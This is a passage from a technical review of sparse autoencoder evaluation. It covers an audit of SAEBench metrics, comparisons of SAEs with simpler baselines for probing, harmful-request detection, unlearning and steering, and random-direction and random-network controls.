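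Probing accuracy tracks MCC reasonably well, but it saturates. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCCs differed widely.

TPP with 10 latents is unrelated to MCC, and its correlation with F1, the other measure of true quality, is −0.69. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent. A valid test should have shown no correlation there. TPP's correlation with MCC on these features was +0.42 with 10 latents and +0.75 with 100, higher than on the features the SAEs could represent.

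SCR's change of sign has a plausible explanation, though he doesn't give one. If an SAE has exactly one latent for the unwanted feature, zeroing that latent removes the bias. But if the test has to zero 500 latents, the other 499 don't represent the unwanted feature, and the classifier may need some of them. In a worse SAE, the unwanted feature is spread over many latents, so zeroing hundreds of them keeps removing bias. Zeroing a large fixed number of latents therefore favours the worse SAE.

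This would also explain why a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, scored lower on SCR with 10 latents than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Real SAEs show a similar decline. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, the SCR score rises to 0.410 when the test zeroes 50 latents, then falls to 0.302 at 500.

At 20 latents, the number SAEBench uses for its main results, SCR's correlation with MCC was still positive, but by 50 it had fallen to −0.31. SAEBench's setting is therefore close to the point where the sign changes, though that point may lie elsewhere in real SAEs. The synthetic SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so zeroing 20 of them is a much larger intervention than zeroing 20 in an SAE with 65,000. On the real SAE of that width, the SCR score kept rising up to 100 latents.

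Chanin also tried three variations of the synthetic data, in which features fire more often, fire less often or vary more in strength. The correlations between SCR with 10 latents and MCC were −0.10, +0.30 and +0.90. He considers these differences too large to be explained by noise in sampling the tasks. But he trained only five SAEs per variation. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the choice of SAEs could account for much of the differences.

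TPP did better on these variations than on the standard data. Its correlations were +0.65 to +0.77 on the variations and +0.18 on the standard data. In both cases he included a perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, which make the SAEs easier to rank. TPP's failure may therefore depend on the particular synthetic data.

### What probing can't detect

The most reliable test in the audit evaluates only an SAE's encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of the 16,000-latent SAE from Gemma Scope, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction.

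| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, so the damage did not change their scores. The shuffled SAE may still be adequate for detecting a concept, but it is useless for removing or changing one. SCR and TPP did detect the damage, and without them RAVEL is the only test in the audit that checks the latents' directions. Reconstruction also checks them, which is a good reason to keep the frontier as a minimum requirement.

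### Rereading the case against the frontier

The main argument against using the frontier to predict downstream usefulness was that Matryoshka SAEs rank fifth on it but lead on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and k-sparse probing. The audit affects these five results differently.

Matryoshka SAEs' lead of 30 to 40 per cent on SCR is probably larger than the noise. Thirty per cent of an SCR score of 0.263 is 0.08, well above the smallest reliable difference of about 0.03. Differences between training seeds add noise, but Matryoshka SAEs led over a range of L0 values, each from a separate training run. The order of the designs also stayed the same when the test zeroed anywhere from 5 to 50 latents.

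Autoencoders that score much higher on SCR don't necessarily have better latents. If SCR partly rewards something other than quality, that may explain the large margin. SCR's positive correlation with MCC at 20 latents makes the result some evidence of quality, but much weaker evidence than the size of the margin suggests.

Matryoshka's lead on TPP should carry almost no weight, because the score is too noisy on the Gemma SAEs and fails the main synthetic test. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found, in an appendix, that SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights had higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on Pythia-1B itself. They cautioned against reading this as a flaw, because classifiers on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. But those classifiers also have less accuracy to lose, which should tend to lower TPP, though it might still rise if weak classifiers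 are easier to disturb.

RAVEL provides the strongest of the surviving results, because the test is precise and is one of the few that can distinguish between similar SAEs. But nobody has been able to check it against known features.

The designs' probing scores, which come from the original suite, are close together. The smallest reliable difference when probing with one latent is 0.035, so neither Matryoshka's lead nor ReLU's surprisingly good result at high L0 is reliable.

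The audit doesn't cover unlearning, because that test needs chat models. It also doesn't cover absorption, which Chanin regards as a diagnosis of one fault and not a general measure of quality. Bussmann and colleagues measured a roughly tenfold gap in absorption between Matryoshka and BatchTopK. A gap that large is hard to attribute to noise, and Matryoshka's nested loss gives a reason to expect it. Smaller gaps, such as p-anneal's advantage over gated, are less reliable.

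The remaining evidence against the frontier as a predictor therefore comes from RAVEL and absorption, with some support from SCR. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs still look worse than SAEs with a similar next-token loss, because they also scored lower on RAVEL and absorption. Brzozowski and Chung's only downstream evidence for aligned training is SCR, so the gains and small losses they report are hard to interpret.

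Chanin's repeated runs also allow a new comparison between SAEs of different widths, because he scored two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer five times each. The last column shows the results of applying his formula to averages of five runs.

| Test | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.002 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.002 |
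| Original probing, 1 latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.010 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.005 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.003 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.014 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.027 |

Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered improves consistently with width in this collection. On the most reliable test, however, the wider SAE is no better with one latent and slightly worse with five. It does slightly better on RAVEL and automated interpretability. It would have looked dramatically worse on SCR alone, and moderately worse on the original probing suite alone. The two SAEs may also differ in L0, so these figures are only suggestive, but they point to a mild rather than severe mismatch between reconstruction and usefulness.

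### How far to trust the audit

The training experiments are small. Chanin trained each of the four very different SAEs only once, and three seeds per variant is the minimum for separating the sources of variation. All these SAEs come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. He notes that the Matryoshka variants may still have been improving after 300 million tokens.

The 35 SAEs have seven L0 values, so the synthetic correlations mix differences between designs with differences in L0. SAEBench compares designs at similar L0, so a correlation computed at a fixed L0 would be a better check of its rankings. The results also assume that MCC or F1 on SynthSAEBench is the true measure of quality. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the designs very differently on the same synthetic data, and a test could not match both rankings.

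Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. His criticism of SCR and TPP is more credible because he is criticizing his own project. But he is judging one of his benchmarks by another, and he left out the absorption score, which he helped create. His reason for excluding it is reasonable, but someone else should run the same checks on it.

### Later work on reliability

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) still reports SCR and TPP with 20 latents. One table compares SAEs whose amounts of training data differ by up to a factor of 100, but SCR scores range only from 0.076 to 0.100 and TPP scores from 0.008 to 0.014. By the audit's thresholds for Gemma, these differences are all too small to establish with a single run. These SAEs also have an L0 above 1,000, far outside the usual range.

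In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure for evaluating automated interpretability on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. Combined, these changes moved the scores more than changes in SAE design did, for all four scoring methods. Detection, the type of method SAEBench uses, was the most stable. The choice of texts could change the ranking of individual latents even when average scores stayed steady. SAEBench applies one procedure to every SAE, so its internal comparisons are less affected, but scores from different papers are not comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues offer a stability check and a reporting checklist as a partial remedy.

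A possible replacement is to test whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares this agreement with what random dictionaries would produce. With limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the agreement between seeds is still within 1.5 per cent of the random level. Longer training raises the agreement. The test needs no labelled concepts, so it avoids the small datasets that make probing and SCR noisy. Agreement alone can't show that the directions are useful, since two SAEs could learn the same absorbed latents.

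## Do the best-ranked autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Simpler methods have usually done as well as SAEs or better at detecting concepts, removing knowledge and steering a model's output. So even the SAE design that scores best on a test may not be worth using for that task.

### Probing with poor data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. The probing suite that Chanin found most reliable uses these datasets. They worked mainly on Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs.

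The SAE probes use 16 or 128 latents on the last token of a text. The baselines are logistic regression on the whole activation vector and four other standard classifiers. The score is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The comparison imitates someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. It tests whether adding SAE probes to the list improves results on new data. With up to 1,024 training examples, this person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would be slightly lower than without SAE probes. This can happen because an SAE probe sometimes does best on the validation data but worse than another method on the test data.

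Logistic regression should do well when data are plentiful. SAE probes might have an advantage when data are poor, because a few meaningful latents leave less room for overfitting. Kantamneni and colleagues tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
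| Label noise | 0 to 50% of labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. It doesn't fire on the French phrase. So the latent seemed to capture the right concept but was narrower than its description.

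SAEs with better frontiers were not clearly better for probing. Within Gemma Scope, width made little difference to probing, although wider SAEs reconstruct better. A higher L0 did help, but it is only a different point on the same frontier. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight kinds of SAE from the SAEBench suite, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka. Newer designs scored slightly higher with 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the improvement was much smaller than the variation in scores. With only eight designs, the comparison could easily have missed a modest real trend. The accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

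The strength of the baseline matters a great deal here. Bricken and other Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, and did the same with each entry of the raw activation vector. This makes sense for latents but works badly for raw entries, which have no particular meaning one at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes pooled in this way beat last-token baselines on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent without pooling. They then gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens:

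$$\text{score} = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector of token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ is the vector used for classification. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. The *Takeaways* post describes this as a pattern throughout the project, in which SAEs looked promising at first but the improvement disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

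### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results on a task with more practical stakes. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect harmful requests, then tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. The data also included innocent requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains.

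Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. Some of the missing information must be in the reconstruction error, so a better frontier might narrow the gap. But someone who only wants a classifier would still have no reason to prefer the reconstruction to the original activations.

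The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They describe their own probing results as disheartening but not enough to justify the decision alone, and also cite negative results on other probing tasks, unlearning and steering. This evidence is not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. But Rajamanoharan also led the work on gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so he had reason to want a different answer. The team advises future SAE researchers to focus "much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more on what limits SAEs downstream, and names Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful example.

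### Unlearning and bias removal

Farrell and colleagues compared clamping biology latents with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights of three layers. One part of RMU's loss changes the direction and size of the model's activations on hazardous text, and another keeps the activations on Wikipedia text as they were.

Clamping latents in a Gemma Scope SAE (16,000 latents, L0 of about 59) removed about as much biology knowledge from gemma-2-2b-it as RMU did. Clamping hurt answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU but seemed to raise next-token loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues conclude that clamping's side effects are similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve.

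RMU is an imperfect baseline, though, because some of its apparent forgetting may be a disrupted ability to answer rather than lost knowledge. After RMU, the older gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent. The comparison used only one SAE, so it can't show whether a better frontier would improve unlearning, but the newer designs in SAEBench were no better at unlearning than ReLU SAEs.

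A simple alternative to using an SAE for bias removal is to delete gendered words from the biographies. Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, acknowledges that this works well on the professor and nurse task. SCR grew out of that task, so a high SCR score doesn't show that removing this bias requires an SAE.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested steering on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, a choice that should favour SAEs.

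One of the simplest competing methods is difference in means. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result to the activations:

$$w = \operatorname{mean}(x^{+}) - \operatorname{mean}(x^{-}), \qquad x' = x + \alpha w$$

Steering with an SAE works the same way, but uses a latent's direction for $w$. For each concept, the strength $\alpha$ was chosen on half of the instructions and evaluated on the other half. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent and relevant answer without the concept scores 0.

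| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Simple prompting and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, both steered far better than SAEs. SAEs steered better than the linear probe, whose direction detects concepts well but steers badly.

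The two SAE rows show that the latent descriptions are part of the problem. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of by matching descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many concepts had a much better latent than the one whose description matched. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the same data, so the test was not demanding. Choosing latents with labelled examples also did not improve steering.

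Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* understated what SAEs can do. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling latents, they report steering close to the benchmark's LoRA result. If so, much of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong latents rather than from the SAE itself. Matching LoRA would still leave SAEs behind prompting on Wu and colleagues' figures, and supervision sacrifices some of the SAE's advantage of not needing labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen also find that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering. That would make the frontier less useful for predicting steering performance, since most of the differences between newer designs occur at low L0.

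### What a ranking is worth on these tasks

Someone who needs to detect harmful requests would use a linear probe no matter which SAE design ranked highest, and someone who wants a model to talk about bridges could ask it to. On such tasks, an SAE's rank is a poor guide to its practical value, whether the rank comes from the sparsity–reconstruction frontier or from a downstream test.

The ranking could still matter if better-ranked designs came closer to the baseline, because a later design might then beat it. The most direct evidence is the comparison of eight designs, which showed at most a slight trend in that direction.

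Most of these studies used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which are older than Matryoshka SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on the outputs of two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. Classifiers on the original outputs identified anatomy with AUCs of 0.907 and 0.912, and the best SAEs kept 90.2 and 93.0 per cent of these scores. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the SAEs kept about 78 and 84 per cent of the performance above chance. This loss is acceptable if a doctor needs to see which features a classifier uses, but the SAEs did not improve classification.

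### Random directions

A random control asks whether training an SAE was necessary for its score. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B alongside three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions stay at random values, and training can change only the encoder.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training can change only the thresholds and the directions.
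- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions start random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

All had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens.

| Test | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, JumpReLU, L0 of 160 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one latent, BatchTopK, L0 of 225 | 0.70 | within 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
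| RAVEL, BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 at L0 of 160 |

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their controls match trained SAEs on reconstruction and on the downstream tests. Only the soft-frozen control comes close on most of the tests, and it isn't really random. Suppose one of its latents starts in direction $r$, and $f$ is a feature orthogonal to $r$. The latent can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about the features.

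The fully frozen versions are better controls. Reconstruction and RAVEL both clearly separate them from the trained SAE. Probing doesn't separate the frozen-decoder version from the trained SAE, because it uses only the encoder, which was trained in both. With a random encoder, probing accuracy falls to 0.65, the same as for raw entries of the activation vector on this layer. The frontier therefore distinguishes trained SAEs from frozen ones better than one-latent probing does.

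The soft-frozen result is stronger evidence against using the frontier to choose between designs. Soft-frozen versions of newer designs explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, so switching from ReLU to a newer design can make up for not letting training choose directions freely. The soft-frozen SAE also scored at least as well as the trained one on RAVEL. This makes Matryoshka SAEs' lead on that test weaker evidence that their directions are ones the model uses, though it may still show that their latents are easier to edit with.

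### Random networks

In a different control, Wesp and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs as usual, but on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights instead of learned ones. Depending on the settings, these SAEs explained 59 to 92 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 to 94 per cent for SAEs on the trained network. But the SAEs on the random network had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65 for identifying anatomy, whereas the best SAE on the trained network reached about 0.82.

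Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the reconstructed vectors contain anything useful. This is more a limit on what explained variance means than evidence about which SAE to choose, because a random network's outputs presumably contain less information about anatomy, and the SAE may have kept most of it. The downstream scores did differ in the right direction, unlike the TPP scores on the random copy of Pythia-1B.

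### Concepts nobody has labelled

Almost all of these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named, which the simpler methods learn from labelled examples or a description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require concepts to be specified in advance. An SAE does not, so it might be most useful for discovering concepts that no one has thought to look for.

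Members of the DeepMind team largely accept this. In the discussion of their post, one member writes that most of the appealing applications of SAEs are in hypothesis generation and discovery, but is unsure whether this should be the field's central focus. Another participant compares SAEs to clustering, a general way to find structure in data, with no claim that it recovers a model's true concepts.

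Marks objects that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work much better on new kinds of data, so the probing results test a hypothesis about sparse classifiers more than the quality of SAEs. He attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and more to cases like those SHIFT was designed for, where people know about an unwanted concept but have no data that isolate it. He says the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder problems, but doesn't refute the argument for it.

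SAEs have led to a few concrete discoveries. For example, the DeepMind team used SAE probes to find formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, that a classifier could exploit. The team thinks it would probably have found them without SAEs, given more time. It then cleaned the data for every method, so the discovery also helped the linear probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical text, but its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for a quarter of them. On these mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, a latent that fired on punctuation led them to notice that AI-written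 texts ended in a full stop more often than human-written ones.

The researchers later showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems. This weakens the claim that SAEs were necessary, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because by then they knew what they were looking for. A fairer test would give one team an SAE and another only simpler tools, and count the problems each finds in data that neither has seen. Marks reports that semantic search (finding texts by meaning) was a good baseline in a model-auditing exercise, so the team with the SAE wouldn't necessarily find more.

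None of these examples compares SAEs with different frontiers. The CoLA latent comes from an SAE with a million latents, which has room for unusual ones. Improving the frontier by making the SAE wider might therefore help with discovery, but one latent is very little evidence.
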